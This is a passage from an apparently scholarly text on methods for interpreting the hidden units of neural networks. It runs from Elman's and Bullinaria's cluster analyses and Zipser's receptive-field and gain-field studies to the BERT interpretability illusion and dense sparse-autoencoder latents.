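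### Elman's nouns and verbs

The most admired cluster tree of the period came from a network that predicts words. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, gave the network context units that hold a copy of the hidden activations from the previous step. The hidden units receive this copy together with the current word, so their activity depends on earlier words as well as the current one.

Elman wrote a program that produced 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 words. He ran them together into one stream of 27,354 words. Each word had its own input unit, so the inputs for "cat" and "dog" were no more alike than those for "cat" and "smash". The network had 150 hidden units and had to predict the next word. It could not do this exactly, since many words can follow "woman", but after six passes through the stream its outputs were close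 to the true probabilities of the possible next words.

He then recorded the 150 hidden activations for every word in the stream, averaged them for each of the 29 words and clustered the averages. Verbs separated from nouns, and divided according to whether they took an object always, sometimes or never. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate. The animate nouns divided further into humans and animals, and the inanimate ones included groups for food and breakable things. Word order was the only evidence for these categories in the training data.

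Elman then replaced "man" with "zog", a word absent from the training data, throughout a new set of sentences and recorded the hidden activity without further training. In the new tree, "zog" appeared where "man" had been, near the other words for humans.

Elman reported Tony Plate's warning that averaging alone could produce such a tree. Hidden activity in this network depends heavily on the preceding words. Suppose that part of the hidden pattern is a trace of the previous word. The average for "cat" then blends the traces of all the words that come before "cat". The average for "mouse" contains almost the same blend, because the program put both words in the same positions, so the two averages would be similar even in a network that had learned nothing.

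In reply, Elman clustered all the individual patterns without averaging them. Every occurrence of a word fell within that word's own branch, and he reported that the tree above the word branches would be the same. Within the branches for "boy" and "girl", occurrences at the start of a sentence tended to group separately from those at the end.

This shows that the individual occurrences were orderly too, not just their averages. It is weaker evidence that the categories came from learning, because even random weights would carry some trace of the context into the hidden units. The "zog" test has the same weakness, since "zog" appeared in exactly the contexts where "man" would have. Clustering the same network's activity before training would distinguish the two explanations, but Elman did not report doing so. The network also predicted the right classes of words, which is better evidence that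 it had learned something about them.

### Words in the wrong cluster

Bullinaria tested cluster analysis on a harder case, his reading network, whose correct answers include many exceptions. The network handles one letter at a time, so its training words produce 12,744 patterns over the 300 hidden units.

He began with averages for the 65 main letter-sound pairs. As in NETtalk, vowels clustered with vowels, consonants with consonants and silent letters with silent letters. One of the few anomalies was the "k" pronounced /k/, which clustered with the silent letters.

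He then clustered the patterns of hidden activity for 72 individual words containing the letter "i", which is short in "tint" and long in "hive". The tree had one main branch for each sound, but the exceptions were in the wrong branches. "Give", which has a short "i", was grouped with "gibe", which has a long one. "Pint", which has a long "i", was grouped with "tint". Words like "bind" and "grind", which follow a smaller rule, were also in the wrong main branch. The network still pronounced all of these words correctly.

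The tree reflected the rule that a final "e" lengthens the vowel before it. Someone reading it would wrongly conclude that the network had learned this rule but not the exceptions. The averages had hidden this problem. In another sample, of words with "o" or "a", the averages were themselves misleading, because those for the different pronunciations of "o" were closer to one another than to the words they were supposed to represent.

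Bullinaria also found that all the distances were about the same. The mean distance between the 65 averages was 4.0, with a standard deviation of 0.6. For the "i" words it was 3.8, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Distances in spaces with many dimensions tend to be similar, because each distance adds up many small differences that are rarely all large or all small. Two random patterns over two on-off units may be identical or completely different, but over 300 units they differ in about 150, give or take nine. Nearly all distances are then close to 12.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.35.

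Bullinaria decided that with distances so alike, clustering "doesn't make much sense anyway". That goes a little too far, since the small differences were enough to separate vowels from consonants, though they were not reliable enough for single words. The exceptions still fell in the wrong clusters when he trained a network with a smaller hidden layer of 30 units, about the minimum for the task.

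### Principal components and scaling

If a tree hides too much, one alternative is to plot the points themselves, which requires reducing their 300 dimensions to two or three. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Plotting the points along the first two directions keeps as much variance as any two-dimensional projection can.

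But a component's share of the variance doesn't measure its importance to the network. In the example network, the first component is almost entirely H1 and accounts for 77 per cent of the variance. If zero is the point where both hidden units are off, the rule cluster lies at 0.99 on this component and the blank pattern at −0.12, close to the "off" patterns. Only one pattern turns H2 on, so H2 varies little over the training set, and a plot of the first component alone doesn't show the exception.

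The same thing happened on a larger scale in Bullinaria's network. The first two components separated the averages for vowels, consonants and silent letters, but many exceptions and words like "bind" remained in the wrong place. The first three components accounted for only 9.6, 7.8 and 6.7 per cent of the variance, about 24 per cent in total. With 30 hidden units, they still accounted for only about 38 per cent.

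Multidimensional scaling places the points on a page and moves them until the distances between pairs are in the same order as in the original space, as nearly as possible. It does not preserve the exact distances. Bullinaria assessed the result by computing the rank correlation between the original and new distances, which is 1 when the order is exactly the same.

| Picture of Bullinaria's 65 averages | Rank correlation with the original distances |
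|---|---|
| Scaling, one dimension | 0.50 |
| Scaling, two dimensions | 0.82 |
| Scaling, three dimensions | 0.88 |
| First two principal components | 0.56 |

For individual words, the correlation was 0.90 in two dimensions, compared with 0.83 for principal components. The exceptions were still misplaced but tended to sit at the edges of clusters. With more words, the correlations weakened, and words that were close together in the original space were often separated on the page. Bullinaria warned against drawing detailed predictions from such a picture, because nobody can tell which of the lost information mattered.

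### Random labels that separate perfectly

Both kinds of picture treat every hidden unit alike and leave out what the experimenter already knows about the task, which discriminant analysis uses. The experimenter labels each point, for example as a long or a short "i", and the method finds the direction that best separates the two groups. It measures the separation as the share of the variance along that direction that lies between the groups rather than within them. If one group has values of 1 and 3 and the other 5 and 7, the share is 0.8. It reaches 1 only when all the points in each group have the same value.

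On 160 words, Bullinaria obtained a share of 1.0000. He then assigned the same words to two groups at random, and again obtained 1.0000.

This happens because a direction in a space of 300 units consists of 300 numbers that the method can choose freely. Giving each of 160 points a particular value sets only 160 conditions, so a solution almost always exists, whatever the values. Using all 511 training examples of the two sounds helped distinguish the true groups from random ones, with 0.98 of the variance explained for the true groups and 0.61 for random ones. The 0.61 is about what chance would produce, since 300 free numbers can account on average for 300/510, or 0.59, of the variance in random labels. But the direction for the true groups failed on new words that the network pronounced correctly.

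Bullinaria then generated 14,766 words and made-up words to determine the direction more precisely. This time thousands overlapped. He adjusted the direction step by step until it classified every one correctly, but it still did not match the network. Words near the border between the two groups should have been those for which the network's output was least decided, but most were not. An earlier conference paper by Bullinaria, *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud*, had reported that the same procedure could also sort the training words by their random labels.

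A method that searches hidden activity for a direction matching a human category may find one only because there are many units. Bullinaria checked for this by shuffling the labels and searching again, which is a good control and takes little effort. In his network with 30 hidden units, the adjusted direction still separated the true groups, but no direction separated the random ones.

### The directions the output weights use

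Why do distances mislead? An output unit responds to a weighted sum of the hidden activations, so when we compare inputs $p$ and $q$, its summed input differs by

$$x^p-x^q=\sum_i w_i\left(h_i^p-h_i^q\right)$$

The size of this difference depends on the distance between the hidden patterns, the size of the weights, and how closely the direction from one pattern to the other aligns with the weights. If that direction is at right angles to the weights, the difference is zero, however far apart the patterns are.

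| Inputs compared in the example network | Distance between hidden patterns | Difference in the output's summed input |
|---|---|---|
| A and B on; nothing on | 1.40 | 0.00 |
| A and B on; C and D on | 0.99 | 9.93 |
| Nothing on; C and D on | 0.99 | 9.93 |

Going from the rule cluster to the blank pattern turns H1 off and H2 on. Both have a weight of 10 to the output, so the two changes cancel exactly. The largest distance between hidden patterns is therefore along the one direction that has no effect on the output.

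Units with no influence can distort the tree further. If we add two hidden units to the example network that come on whenever C is on, and give each a weight of 0 to the output, the answers stay the same for all sixteen patterns. But any two patterns that differ in C are now at least 1.40 apart, and the tree first separates patterns with C from patterns without it. This division would look like the network's main distinction, although C has no effect on the answer unless A, B and D are all off.

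Bullinaria's words have the same problem in a less extreme form. "Pint" and "tint" share three letters in the same positions, so they produce similar activity in most of the 300 hidden units. Their activity only has to differ along the directions set by the output weights for the two vowel sounds. A measure that adds up the differences across all 300 units can easily miss this difference.

### Contributions instead of activations

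One fix is to multiply each activation by its outgoing weight before comparing patterns. The product, called a contribution, is the amount a hidden unit sends to an output unit for one input. The two idle units have contributions of 0 for every pattern, so they no longer affect the comparison, and the example network's tree returns to its original three clusters.

Sanger introduced contribution analysis in 1989 and applied it to a small version of NETtalk. According to Shultz and Elman's *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, he built a three-dimensional table with a contribution for every combination of output unit, hidden unit and input. He then took slices of the table and found the principal components of each. A slice for one output unit shows how control of that output is distributed among the hidden units, while a slice for one hidden unit shows which outputs that unit is responsible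 for.

Shultz and Elman needed contributions because they trained their networks with cascade-correlation, which adds hidden units one at a time and connects each directly to every later unit. The input units also connect directly to the outputs, so hidden activity alone accounts for only part of what the outputs receive. A table of contributions can include every connection into an output unit.

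They trained three networks on each of several tasks. In one task, the network received two numbers, a signal to add or multiply them, and a third number to compare with the result. It had to report whether the result was greater than, less than or equal to the third number. The networks recruited different numbers of hidden units, and their components differed in detail. But all three networks separated the three possible answers and also separated addition from multiplication, even though they did not have to report the operation.

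Sanger's definition also multiplies each contribution by the sign of the correct answer, so that a positive value always means help and a negative one harm. This extra step caused trouble when Shultz and Elman used the definition on a task in which the network has to identify which of two interlocking spirals a point belongs to. Each point on one spiral has a mirror image on the other, straight through the centre. The components treated every point and its mirror image alike, as if the network could not distinguish the spirals.

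The sign adjustment had hidden the difference between a point and its mirror image. If a point produces contributions of 3 and −2 and its mirror image produces −3 and 2, multiplying the second pair by −1 makes the two identical. Shultz and Elman suggested that leaving the sign out might be worthwhile, partly because a network has no access to the correct answers when it processes an input. Without the sign, however, one can no longer see at a glance which contributions help.

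The example network supports leaving out the extra step. In the original network, the scaled contributions make H1 appear to help only the rule. In the equivalent version with H1's signs reversed, they make H1 look helpful for the eleven patterns whose answer is "off" and harmful for the blank one. Without the extra step, both versions have the same differences between patterns and therefore the same tree.

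Contributions can also be used to predict the effects of damage. Bullinaria divides each contribution by the output unit's total, including its bias. If the ratio is above 1, removing that contribution alone reverses the answer. In the example network, when A and B are on, H1's contribution is 9.93 and the total is 4.93, so the ratio is about 2. Adding a duplicate of H1 raises the total to 14.9 and lowers the ratio to 0.67, which is why the network survived the loss of either copy.

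In a simple model that Bullinaria had studied with Chater, every input depended on at least one such critical contribution when the network had the fewest possible hidden units, but no input did when it had more than 150. Bullinaria found it worrying that a reasonably robust network needed tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of units. Small networks are easier to explain, but they may be poor guides to how larger ones respond to damage.

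### Looking along the output weights

For his reading network, Bullinaria preferred a simpler solution, which was to use the weights from the hidden units to each speech sound's output unit as the direction for that sound. He took a word's position along a direction to be the output unit's summed input, including the bias. A point is positive along the direction for its own sound and negative along the others. The 38 directions were nearly perpendicular, at 84 degrees on average, so he could plot them in pairs without much distortion.

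When the words were plotted with the long and short "i" as the two axes, every word fell on the correct side, including "give" and "pint". The words within each group were widely scattered, because once an output is close to 0 or 1, a larger summed input barely changes it. Discriminant analysis looks for a direction that makes each group as compact as possible, but the network can produce correct outputs without compact groups. In the network with 300 hidden units, the direction found by discriminant analysis was 113 degrees away from the one the network used, where 90 degrees would mean no relation. In the network with 30 hidden units, the angle was 24 degrees.

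The words nearest the border tended to be exceptions such as "pint", regular words with irregular neighbours such as "hive", and words with two pronunciations such as "wind". During training, similar words with different vowels pull such a word in both directions, so it crosses to the correct side late and stays near the border. If the time taken to produce a sound depends on how strongly its output unit is driven, these words should be the slowest to read aloud. Bullinaria reports that this prediction broadly agrees with experiments on people, especially for rare words.

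He also used the plot to explain the effects of damaging the network. Multiplying all the weights by a number below 1 moves every hidden activation towards 0.5. All the words then drift in roughly the same direction across the plot, and those that started nearest the border cross it first. These are mostly rare words with irregular pronunciations, which the damaged network pronounces as if they were regular. People with surface dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage, make the same kind of error. Four other kinds of damage had similar effects, but none produced the opposite disorder, in which people can read familiar words but not made-up ones.

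This is much better evidence than a tidy tree, because positions in the undamaged network predicted which words would fail in the damaged one. However, the method only works when each output unit stands for one thing and a single layer of weights connects the hidden units to the outputs. It also can't reveal any distinction that the outputs don't make. In the example network, the rule patterns and the blank pattern both project to 4.93, and the difference between the rule and the exception disappears. Contributions preserve that difference, because H1 sends the 9.93 in one case and H2 in the other.

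### Swapping one hidden pattern for another

Replacing one hidden pattern with another and observing the output is a more direct test of whether a group matters. Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) did this in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, using small recurrent networks that predicted the next letter in sequences containing the string ABCD. They sorted each unit's activations into a few levels, so that each hidden pattern became a short code. Using a table of these codes, they could identify the current input with perfect accuracy on test sequences.

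They then replaced the hidden pattern for one letter with the pattern for another and gave the network a new input letter. The prediction changed to the letter that fit the transplanted pattern and the new input. The network's next output therefore depended on which group its hidden pattern came from. However, transplanting a whole pattern doesn't show which of its units were responsible.

For larger networks, including language models, Wu and colleagues look for a group of units associated with a particular word or concept. They average each hidden unit's activity wherever the concept occurs and keep the units that always stay close to their average. A new pattern counts as an instance of the concept if its activity in those units is close enough to the averages. Measuring distance over only these units leaves out the hundreds of irrelevant differences that Bullinaria's trees added up. But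 the method chooses units because they are steady, and a steady unit may have no influence on the network's output.

This would happen in the example network with the two idle units. Among the eight patterns with C on, three units keep the same value: the two idle ones, which are always on, and H2, which is always off. Together they would identify C without a mistake. To find out which ones the network uses, we can transplant their values into the blank pattern one at a time. Turning on either idle unit doesn't change the answer, but turning off H2 changes it from on to off.

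## Responses: mapping what a single unit detects

Physiologists who study vision record from one cell while showing an animal small stimuli in different places, and note where the stimuli raise or lower the cell's activity. The resulting map is the cell's receptive field. In the late 1980s, several researchers did the same with trained networks. The experiment is much easier there because the researcher can record every unit exactly and present any stimulus. Choosing the stimuli is the hard part, since the map contains only the responses to those presented.

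*The Back Propagation Technique For Modeling Cortical Computation* (Zipser, 1989) describes a typical procedure. Zipser moved a spot of activity over every possible position in the input. On a separate display for each hidden unit, he darkened the point at the spot's position roughly in proportion to the unit's activation. White contour lines joined points of equal activation.

### Receptive fields, weights and projective fields

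A unit's receptive field differs from its incoming weights, but the two are closely related if the unit gets its input directly from the input layer. This was the case in Hinton's family trees network, where only one person unit was on at a time. Because the logistic function always rises, the effects of inputs turned on one at a time rank in the same order as their weights, but they aren't proportional to them. For example, a unit with a bias of 0 and weights of 1, 2 and 4 has an activation of 0.50 at rest. The three inputs raise it by 0.23, 0.38 and 0.48, so the largest weight has only about twice the effect of the smallest, despite being four times as large.

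Neither description covers the unit's effect on the rest of the network. Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, introduced the term "projective field" for a neuron's connections to neurons at later stages. This needs a separate name because units with the same responses can have different effects. P and Q, the two extra units that cancelled each other in the example network, respond alike to every stimulus, but P turns the output on and Q turns it off.

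### Light spots and dark spots

Mapping the example network with spots takes only five presentations: a blank and each of the four inputs alone. One can also start with all four inputs on and turn them off one at a time, as if moving a dark spot over a light background.

| Stimulus | H1 | H2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark background (nothing on) | 0.000 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Light spot at A or B | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
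| Light spot at C or D | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Light background (everything on) | 0.993 | 0.000 | 0.993 |
| Dark spot at A or B | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Dark spot at C or D | 0.993 | 0.000 | 0.993 |

H1 hardly responds to light spots because it needs A and B together, and a single spot never provides both. A physiologist would probably dismiss it as unresponsive. The output unit is on for the blank and off for every spot, so its map is nearly identical to H2's. Someone with only these results would conclude that the network detects an empty input and nothing else.

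Dark spots give the opposite impression. H1's map is now correct, since the unit turns off when A or B turns off and ignores C and D. H2 is silent throughout, and the output unit looks like a copy of H1. The output unit has two functions, the rule and the exception, and each map shows only one of them, with no sign of the other.

Testing pairs of light spots would reveal what H1 detects, and four inputs make only six pairs. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs, and testing them all would still miss a unit that needs three inputs at once. The experimenter can present all sixteen possible patterns to the example network, but 100 on-off inputs have about 10³⁰ patterns. In practice the experimenter has to guess which combinations matter, or record the unit's responses to the patterns it was trained on.

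### Networks trained on bars and edges

Moorhead, Haig and Clement (1989), in *An Investigation of Trained Neural Networks from a Neurophysiological Perspective*, used back-propagation to train networks to respond selectively to computer-generated bars and edges. They then compared maps of the trained units made from the weights with maps made from the units' responses to spots.

The two maps agreed for the hidden units, though for units connected directly to the inputs this follows more or less from the arithmetic. The output units' responses to spots matched neither the weights from the hidden units nor Moorhead and colleagues' qualitative analysis of how the networks worked. They attributed part of the discrepancy to the activation function used in back-propagation.

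The example network shows how that function can cause such a mismatch. The output unit has no direct connection to A, so to give A a "weight" to the output we have to multiply along each path and add the results:

$$A:\; 10\times10 + (-10)\times10 = 0 \qquad\qquad C:\; 0\times10 + (-10)\times10 = -100$$

B is the same as A, and D is the same as C. If the hidden units passed on their summed inputs unchanged, the responses to spots would match these numbers exactly, so A and B would have no effect and C and D would turn the output off. With logistic hidden units, light spots at all four inputs turn the output off about equally, and dark spots affect the output only at A and B, which each have a combined weight of zero.

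The stimuli may explain some of the rest. A bar or an edge turns on many neighbouring inputs together, and training on bars and edges does not teach a network to respond sensibly to a lone spot. As with H1, a unit that responds only to most of a bar would appear almost unresponsive when tested with single spots.

### Bar detectors that respond to shading

Many cells in the visual cortex respond best to a bright bar or an edge at a particular angle. Researchers commonly believed that these cells detect bars and edges as a first step towards outlining objects. Lehky and Sejnowski's network gave reason to doubt this. They trained it to work out the curvature of simple geometrical surfaces from the gradual change from light to dark across their images. The task did not require finding bars or edges, but the network's units developed receptive fields surprisingly similar to those of the supposed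 bar and edge detectors. Nobody had associated such receptive fields with shading before.

A unit with three inputs is enough to see how this can happen. Suppose it receives the brightness at three neighbouring points, with weights of −1, 2 and −1:

| Stimulus | Brightness at the three points | Summed input |
|---|---|---|
| Thin bright bar | 0, 1, 0 | 2 |
| Rounded surface, brightest in the middle | 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 1 |
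| Evenly lit surface | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Steady change from dark to light | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0 |

The unit responds most strongly to the bar, but it also responds to a rounded surface. It doesn't respond to an even surface or a steady gradient. It measures how quickly the brightness gradient changes, which is useful for judging curvature. An experimenter who tested only bars would call it a bar detector. The receptive field alone doesn't show whether the network uses the unit to find lines or to judge shape, because that depends on which later units it feeds.

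Lehky and Sejnowski presented their result as an illustration of how hard it is to deduce a neuron's function from its receptive field. This modest conclusion is well supported, because the network shows that the same receptive fields are compatible with at least two functions. It doesn't prove that the cortical cells are for shading.

### Cells that combine gaze with vision

Andersen and Zipser drew a more ambitious conclusion from a similar resemblance. They studied area 7a, part of the posterior parietal cortex of monkeys. Damage to the posterior parietal cortex leaves people and monkeys able to see but unable to reach accurately for what they see. Reaching requires the brain to combine where an image falls on the retina with where the eyes are pointing. If the image is 10 degrees to the right of the centre of gaze, and the eyes are turned 20 degrees to the right, the object is 30 degrees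 to the right of the head's midline.

*The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations* (Andersen and Zipser, 1988) describes recordings in which a monkey, with its head held still, looked at each of nine points while a stimulus flashed at the same place on its retina. One cell responded strongly when the monkey looked up and to the left, less when it looked straight ahead, and not at all when it looked down and to the right. The cell's receptive field stayed at the same place on the retina, and only the strength of the response changed. Andersen and Zipser called the pattern of response strengths over the nine directions a gain field. To rule out an effect of the background, they used prisms to make the monkey move its eyes without moving the background's image on the retina. The effect of eye position remained in 11 of 12 cells.

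Andersen and Zipser described a cell's firing rate as a product, $A = G \times W$, where the gain $G$ depends on the direction of gaze and $W$ on the position of the image on the retina. Suppose a cell fires 20 times a second for its best stimulus when the monkey looks left, and the gain halves when it looks straight ahead. A rate of 10 could then mean the best stimulus with the eyes straight ahead, or a less effective one with the eyes to the left. An object's location can be worked out from the rates of several cells with different gain fields, but not from one such cell alone. Andersen and Zipser never found a cell that responded to a fixed place relative to the head wherever the monkey looked.

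They then trained a network to do the conversion. It had a 10 × 10 grid of input units for the retina, with centres 8 degrees apart, and four more input units for the horizontal and vertical position of the eyes. These fed a layer of hidden units, nine in one simulation, which fed two or four output units that had to give the object's position relative to the head. After about 1,000 trials the error was smaller than the grid spacing.

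The hidden units developed receptive fields that stayed in place on the retina and gain fields like those of the cells, although nobody had trained them to have either. Many of the gain fields were roughly planar, meaning that the response grew steadily as the gaze moved in one direction. Zipser later gave these percentages, counting planar or steadily changing gain fields together for the response to the stimulus alone:

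| | Total activity | Response to the stimulus alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cells in area 7a | 80% | 55% |
| Network whose outputs rise steadily with position | 100% | 78% |
| Network whose outputs each prefer one position | 100% | 36% |

### How adding can look like multiplying

The network's units only add their inputs, so it may seem odd that they behave like cells that multiply. The logistic function accounts for this. Suppose a stimulus adds 2 to a hidden unit's summed input, and the signal for eye position sets the level from which it starts:

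| Summed input from eye position and bias | Activation without stimulus | Activation with stimulus | Response to the stimulus |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.10 |

At the low end of a unit's sigmoid curve, moving the eyes raises both the background activity and the response, as if one multiplied the other. Near the middle, the background changes but the response doesn't. Near the top, the response shrinks as the background rises. Andersen and Zipser had seen all three patterns in real cells and explained them by where on the curve each cell was operating.

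But by the same calculation, the 100 per cent in the table is mostly a consequence of how the network was built, so this part of the resemblance isn't good evidence that the network learned the brain's method. In the simulations with linear eye-position inputs, the weighted sum of those inputs is a tilted plane over the directions of gaze, whatever the weights are. The logistic function bends the plane but can't reverse its slope. For a given stimulus, every hidden unit's total activity must therefore rise steadily in one direction of gaze, before training as well as after it.

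The comparison of receptive fields has a related problem, because it's hard to say which field would have counted against the model. Andersen and Zipser sorted the fields into three classes by complexity and showed similar examples from cells and model units in each. The trained network seldom produced fields as complex as those in the third class, which resembled the fields of an untrained network. According to Zipser, three of the most complex model fields in his comparison came from hidden units that still had their random starting weights. Training smoothed the fields and tended to leave a single peak. Real cells with simple fields therefore matched the trained units, while some with complex fields matched the untrained ones, and both kinds of match counted as a success for the model.

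### What a resemblance can establish

The argument from resemblance is roughly that if a network trained on a task develops units with the same responses as cells in some part of the brain, that part of the brain probably performs the same task in a similar way. Andersen and Zipser thought the similarity suggested that area 7a used the same algorithm that back-propagation had found. Zipser added that this did not mean the brain learns by back-propagation, though he thought it might use some analogous procedure.

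A later model supports his caution. In *A more biologically plausible learning rule for neural networks*, Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan used reinforcement learning to train a network on the same problem, and it behaved much like the back-propagation networks and the recorded cells. So the resemblance doesn't depend on one learning rule, which makes it more likely to come from the task. But it could also come from features the models share, such as the way each unit adds its inputs.

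One of Zipser's own networks shows how responses can mislead. He trained it to copy round spots from a 10 × 10 input grid to an output grid of the same size through two hidden units, which came to encode the spot's position along two perpendicular axes. After training, he presented a bar at 25 different angles. Both units were strongly tuned to its orientation, with preferred angles 90 degrees apart. One unit's activity increased at its preferred angle and the other's decreased. A physiologist who tested the units with bars would have reported two orientation detectors, although the network had been trained only on round spots, which have no orientation. When Zipser repeated the training from different random weights, the axes came out at a different angle, so the orientation each unit preferred presumably depended on the starting weights.

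Resemblance still has some value. In the parietal case it was not the only evidence, because damage to the region disturbs reaching and the cells there receive the two signals that the conversion needs. The match was also incomplete. Andersen and Zipser reported that about 22 per cent of the cells had gain fields with a peak, which the model did not produce, and suggested that those cells might not take part in the conversion. They had also found no cells in area 7a that behaved like the model's output units. They thought such cells might be in another area, or might not exist at all if the brain keeps the information spread over many cells until the eye or hand moves.

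Andersen and Zipser were less cautious about the background activity. Among the cells with planar total activity, background and response changed together in 28 per cent, only the response changed in 48 per cent, and they changed in different ways in 24 per cent. The model reproduced the first pattern mainly when its biases could change in training, the second when they were fixed, and the third when the output units each preferred one position. From this, Andersen and Zipser suggested that about half the cells receive inhibition that learning doesn't adjust. But a model with a different setting for each group of cells is bound to fit better than one with a single setting, and the proportions alone can't show that the brain has corresponding settings.

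A comparison between a network and the brain is more convincing if both also change in the same way. Zipser trained another network on spots seen by two model eyes, whose images differed slightly depending on the spot's distance. All its hidden units responded to both eyes. When he made the difference between the images large and random, each hidden unit came to respond to only one eye. He compared this to animals whose eyes cannot converge properly, which lose the cells that respond to both eyes. It is easier to assemble a collection of similar-looking receptive fields than to pass this test, which the network could have failed.

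### Units with several meanings

Researchers usually map a unit in a language model by running a large collection of text through the model and reading the passages that activate the unit most. If the passages have something in common, researchers take that to be what the unit detects. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that what a unit appears to detect can depend entirely on the collection. BERT, a language model from Google, represents each sentence in its final layer by 768 numbers, and the team treated each number as the activation of one neuron.

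The top sentences for neuron 221 from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described somebody taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Any one of these collections would have suggested a neat explanation of the neuron that the other two contradicted. Similarly, light spots suggest one function for the example network's output unit, and dark spots suggest another.

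Bolukbasi and colleagues then checked how common this was. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some contained the top sentences for a random direction (a randomly weighted sum of all 768 neurons), and the rest contained random sentences.

| Ten sentences chosen by | Sets tested | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
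|---|---|---|---|
| A single neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| A random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Chance | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns for neurons were real in that random sentences rarely had them. But patterns were just as common for random directions as for neurons, and about as strong, covering on average 6.9 of the ten sentences for random directions and 6.8 for neurons. A readable pattern in the top sentences is therefore no evidence that the neuron has a special role. Bullinaria's experiment with shuffled labels had shown a similar danger in looking for directions that separate known groups. But the 2018 ablation work had found that single units in image classifiers were more specialized than random combinations, so the result for BERT may not apply to every kind of network.

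Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the way BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences that activate a neuron most strongly will therefore probably be alike, even if the neuron doesn't detect what they share, and in another collection of text the top sentences may share a different pattern. The four collections of text also occupied mostly separate regions of BERT's representation space, so a simple classifier could usually tell which collection a sentence came from. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four.

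Some meanings carried over from one collection to another. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for words that became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. They found such a trend in 27 per cent of word-neuron pairs in the novels and 23 per cent in one of the Wikipedia collections. The trend went the same way in both for 5.9 per cent of pairs, compared with about 3 per cent expected if the trends in the two collections were unrelated. There was therefore some real agreement, though much less than one would expect from a single collection.

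### Learned directions instead of neurons

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds in several unrelated kinds of context. One reason to study combinations of neurons is that they may be easier to explain. Suppose text about music gives two neurons activations of 1 and 1, and text about football gives them 1 and −1. The first neuron is on for both subjects, so it has no single meaning. The sum of the two activations is 2 for music and 0 for football, and the first minus the second is 0 for music and 2 for football. Each of these combinations is a direction in the space of activations, and each responds to only one of the subjects.

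A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to find such directions without being told what to look for. It turns a model's activations $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $f$, called latents, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here σ is any suitable activation function. Training penalizes or prevents activating many latents at once, in the hope that each will represent one thing. Researchers then interpret a latent much as they would a neuron, by reading the text that activates it.

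Many latents seem to have a fixed meaning, but not all do. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads. In Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, some of these latents formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and each member of a pair responded to different things in different texts. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

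To test this, Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one latent or the other while it continued a text, then used another language model to judge which latent's examples the continuation resembled more. The judgement was inconclusive in 2 to 5 per cent of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53 to 80 per cent when they came from other texts. An explanation that worked well in one text was therefore of little use in the next, as with neuron 221. These figures cover only the eleven pairs for which steering worked best, so they don't measure how well latents in general can be explained. They do show that replacing neurons with learned directions doesn't guarantee one meaning per direction.

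To test whether such latents were a flaw of the autoencoder, Sun and colleagues removed the dense latents' directions from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned hardly any dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other latents, the new autoencoder still learned dense ones. The shifting meanings therefore probably reflect something in the language model itself.

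Other dense latents were easier to explain by what they influence than by what activates them. One was active on 16 per cent of tokens, too many to suggest an obvious subject, but of the 100 tokens whose probability it affected most, 98 began with the letter R. This explains the latent by its projective field, in Lehky and Sejnowski's sense. Neither approach explained a further group, which activated in no clear pattern and mostly promoted tokens that were rare in the model's training data. When Sun and colleagues ablated one pair of these latents, the model's probabilities for the next token became more concentrated. The effect was much smaller when they held fixed a later step that rescales all the activations together, so the pair seems to act mainly by changing that scale rather than by promoting particular words.

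## Bands: reading the levels at which a unit responds

Most maps of a unit's responses concentrate on the inputs that activate it most strongly. But a unit may respond at 0.8 to one kind of input, 0.1 to another and 0 to the rest, and the lower levels may carry information too. In *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands* (1995), Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues at the University of Alberta therefore looked at every level that a hidden unit took over the whole training set. They reported that, in networks built from an unusual kind of unit, the levels fell into distinct groups, or bands, and that the inputs in almost every band had something in common.

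### Units tuned to one value

A value unit has a bell-shaped activation function instead of the logistic curve, so it is active only when its summed input is near one particular value. Dawson, Perez and Sylvestre (2020), in *Artificial Neural Networks Solve Musical Problems With Fourier Phase Spaces*, give the function as

$$y = e^{-\pi(x-\mu)^2}$$

where $x$ is the summed input and $\mu$ is the value to which the unit is tuned. The activation is 1 when $x$ equals $\mu$, 0.46 when it is 0.5 away in either direction, 0.04 when it is 1 away and practically 0 when it is 2 away.

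A single value unit can compute exclusive-or, whereas a logistic output unit needs a hidden unit to do so. The value unit can do this with a weight of 1 from each input and a peak response at a net input of 1. One active input then produces the peak response, while zero or two active inputs put the net input 1 away from the peak and give an activation of 0.04. Dawson's *Artificial Neural Networks and Music* (2018) adds that networks of value units tend to need fewer hidden units for complex problems and often learn faster.

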